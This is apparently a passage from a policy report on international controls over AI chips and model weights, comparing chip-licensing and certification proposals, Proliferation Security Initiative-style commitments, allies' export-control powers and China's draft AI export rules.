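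The Atlantic Council distinguishes two strands of American policy on AI supply chains, one that protects technology from rivals and one that promotes American technology among friendly countries. Pax Silica belongs mostly to the second, which helps it recruit members, but the projects it promotes have also drawn opposition. More than 70 organisations in the Philippines have formed a network against a planned industrial hub in New Clark City, which they say would strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

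### Licensing and tracking every chip

Proposals from outside government would give a coalition much more to do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments should guard advanced AI chips much as they guard fissile material, the uranium or plutonium used in bombs. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

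The proposed system begins with a licence. A seller would tell the government who the final user was, and the owner would need approval before reselling or moving the chips. Officials would keep a record of where the chips were and visit data centres to check it. Owners who declared chips broken or obsolete would have to prove they had disposed of them. The chips' built-in software could restrict them if they left an approved location.

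The United States could impose most of these measures through its existing export law, including the foreign direct product rule, though a few allies would have to let inspectors in. None of the measures requires a treaty body. They would address the main weakness of the Megaspeed case, in which nobody had a duty to tell officials where the servers went after the first sale.

If chips could be disabled remotely, officials could also interdict a shipment they had missed in port by making the chips useless, so they would depend less on the port state's cooperation. This may alarm allies, because a government that could disable smuggled chips in Shenzhen could presumably disable lawful ones in Paris. After the order to Anthropic in June 2026, French officials would want to know who controlled this capability. Washington could share control with its partners, but requiring several governments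 to agree would slow action against smugglers.

The proposal does less for model weights. The strategy relies on developers to guard them better, because a register cannot track a copied file.

### Chips for certified states

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, set out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would make a state's access to chips depend on how it regulates its own developers. Companies would have to report large training runs in advance, protect their models and submit them to safety tests. An international AI agency would check that each state enforced such rules, and members would not export advanced chips to states it had not certified.

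The agency would develop out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes. It would start by testing models, then work out common safeguards, monitor whether states kept to them, and finally try out inspections of data centres. The controls on chips would develop in parallel:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity and an entry in a register.
2. Owners document every change of hands, and auditors check chips at random.
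3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips themselves.
4. The agreement supports the agency's safeguards, so that a state that fails them loses its supply.

Auditors might not need to visit every site. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not answer in time, it may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn only that the chip was in use, not what it was doing.

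This plan needs a treaty body, because states that distrust Washington would put little trust in a certificate it issued. The first steps don't require one, since Nvidia and a handful of governments could set up a register now, and the safety institutes already test models together. Belfield expects the whole process to take years or decades.

A certificate open to every state would also partly address the objection about legitimacy. A government outside the American alliance could gain access to chips by meeting published conditions, whereas the quotas in the 2025 framework depended on Washington's judgement. Belfield wants the agency to promote research and share benefits as well as enforce the rules, much like the bargain that persuaded most states to renounce nuclear weapons.

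The best evidence that such a regime is possible is the small number of suppliers. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an advanced AI chip depend on one to three companies. Controlling AI chips could therefore take fewer states than controlling centrifuge parts.

The plan also assumes, as Belfield states openly, that leading models will keep requiring ever more computing power. If developers learn to do much more with the same chips, an agreement on chips constrains them less. The efficiency that Moonshot reported for Kimi K3 suggests this could happen, though one company's improvement does not remove the need for chips.

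Belfield's most relevant idea for protecting weights is a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train leading models at a few heavily guarded sites, leaving fewer places from which weights could be stolen. The project would need a contract among allies rather than an agency with worldwide powers, but it would protect only the models the allies trained.

### PSI's commitments applied to AI

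Both proposals are modeled on nuclear material controls and the related treaties. A coalition based on PSI would be more modest, with states promising to use powers they already have. The table compares five of PSI's commitments with their nearest equivalents for AI.

| PSI commitment | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share information quickly | Exists in part. Governments exchange tips and requests case by case, often slowly | Could be built. Agencies could warn developers about intruders and tell allies which accounts distillers use |
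| Strengthen national law | Exists in part. EU licences and Malaysian permits cover AI chips | Exists in part. EU law requires the largest developers to guard their weights, but the United States has dropped its export control on them |
| Inspect in port | Exists where national law covers the goods | No counterpart on the network. Officials could inspect hosts and data centres instead |
| Allow boarding | Could be built. Existing boarding agreements cover only weapons of mass destruction | No counterpart. Consent to seize a server is the nearest equivalent |
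| Deny transit | Could be built. States can already refuse a suspect flight but have not agreed to do so for chips | No counterpart. Cloud companies could refuse to run a particular model |

Sharing information about chips should be easier than sharing it about missile parts. PSI tips often come from spies, so governments hesitate to pass them on. Commercial records contain much of what a customs officer needs to know about a crate of servers, such as who bought them, who paid and which serial numbers the manufacturer shipped. A shared register of serial numbers and known shell companies would give the officer that information within minutes. Chip and server companies would have to contribute, however, and Super Micro's limited cooperation with Singapore suggests that some will do so only if the law requires it.

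In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, announced a platform called Pax Pass for partners that ship valuable AI goods through Panama, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). In August the State Department invited bids to build the Silicon Highway, which appears to be the same system or a closely related one. The Silicon Highway would compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to identify risky cargo, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Trusted shippers would get faster clearance, but customs officers would still make the decisions under national law.

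The system could help an officer notice that a crate declared as "adapters" weighs as much as a crate of servers. It could also help a smuggler who registered as a trusted shipper. This danger is realistic, since Megaspeed had Nvidia's certification. The project is at a very early stage. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing showed $0 in total funding, and Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had won the contract.

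Boarding agreements for AI chips would probably be the least useful addition. The United States could ask the eleven states that have signed boarding agreements on weapons to extend them to chips, and one of the eleven, Panama, has also joined Pax Silica. But AI servers are valuable enough to send by air, so denying transit to aircraft matters more. States already have that power, so the members would only have to agree on the grounds for using it and on whom to call, and then act within hours.

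Commitments that depend on border checks have no equivalent for model weights, because nobody can open an encrypted file in transit. Members could agree to inspect companies that host models and to order their own cloud providers not to run stolen ones. This would deny the thief some customers and convenient computing power, but the thief would still have the weights.

States in the PSI also promise not to transport weapons cargoes themselves to states or groups of concern. The equivalent for weights would be a promise not to allow publication of models above an agreed level of danger. This would be the most effective commitment a coalition could make about weights, because only the developer has copies before release. It would also be the hardest to agree on, and it would not bind anyone outside the coalition.

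### What allies' laws allow

A coalition of this kind can do only what its members' laws permit. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston, compares the powers of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China with those of the United States as of early 2025. It divides export controls into four types.

Controls on listed goods are the allies' strongest power. All the allies studied can add items to their lists without waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Netherlands added chipmaking machines in 2023 under an EU provision on public security, and Japan added 23 types of equipment under a 1949 law.

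Controls on particular buyers are much weaker. The EU and its member states have no equivalent of the American Entity List and must use sanctions to restrict a named company. Japan's list covers only organisations involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. When CSIS wrote, no ally had publicly restricted Chinese AI and chip firms by name, but Taiwan added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its own list in June 2025.

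Controls on how a buyer uses unlisted goods mostly cover weapons and military uses, so they would seldom apply to a commercial AI company. The allies apply controls on services, the fourth type, only to weapons of mass destruction. The United States interprets these controls far more broadly and forbids Americans to help make advanced chips in China. This gap matters a great deal for remote access, because a company that rents out computing power provides a service and exports no goods. A European data centre could probably rent its chips to a Chinese developer without a licence, unless the American conditions on those chips forbade it.

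No ally has a full equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule. When Japan began to require licences in 2019 for chemicals that South Korean chipmakers used, Japanese companies defeated the purpose by moving production to subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal. A coalition can rely on the American rule to close such gaps, but its members are then enforcing US law and lose the advantage of having their own.

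The EU's entry for AI chips and Malaysia's permits, both from 2025, have strengthened the law on goods since the study, but they have not changed its main finding that allies' willingness and enforcement capacity matter as much as their authority. The Dutch and Japanese controls illustrate this finding, and they also show that a coalition gives buyers time to stock up if it announces a restriction months before it applies. Both governments announced their plans in March 2023, but the Japanese controls took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, mostly from those two countries.

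### A coalition without China

The San Francisco Declaration does not name China, but readers in Beijing almost certainly understood that it was aimed at China. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's official science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security.

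A coalition to restrict AI chips can work without China, because China is the main buyer it aims to exclude and the most important suppliers are elsewhere. Its success depends on whether those suppliers and the transit states cooperate, and on how quickly Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers catch up.

Weights differ from chips because China is a leading supplier of them. A coalition that secured every closed model in America and Europe would have had no effect on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Only Beijing has both legal authority over Moonshot and officials who can visit its offices, so what China does by itself may matter most to an AI coalition.

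On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

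The draft is more lenient toward open-source models. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for exports of other open-source technology. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. In these respects the draft resembles the American framework of January 2025, which also exempted open weights and did not restrict remote use. Both governments proposed to protect the models their companies keep private while leaving the open models that spread their influence mostly unrestricted.

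The exemption for technology that is already public may not cover a model's first release, because a model is not public until its developer publishes it. That release might therefore count as an export that needs a simplified licence. If Chinese officials interpret the rule that way, they could delay or refuse the next release like Kimi while the weights are still on the developer's servers, which no foreign coalition can do. They seem unlikely to do so, since open models have won Chinese companies users around the world and Beijing has presented openness as a virtue.

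China would also be well equipped to enforce such a decision. According to CSIS, at least five Chinese laws since 2020 have strengthened the country's economic security powers, and Beijing can now apply its controls to particular countries, named buyers and goods outside its territory. China is legally better prepared than most American allies to help control AI transfers.

The two sides could restrain the most dangerous releases without joining the same group. Each could require its own developers to pass a similar test before publishing weights, and each could check the other's published models, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. Neither could easily check the other's private models, but a rule about publication would not require that, because everyone could see a breach on the day it happened.

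Belfield's plan for a joint allied project leaves agreements with adversaries until after the allies have built it. That order makes sense for chips, because the coalition needs its own members first. For weights, waiting that long may be too late, because Chinese developers are already publishing models that are months behind the best closed ones. A coalition could offer China easier access to chips in return for restraint over weights. That access is probably the strongest offer it can make, although the US government has already given some of it away by allowing H200 sales to China.
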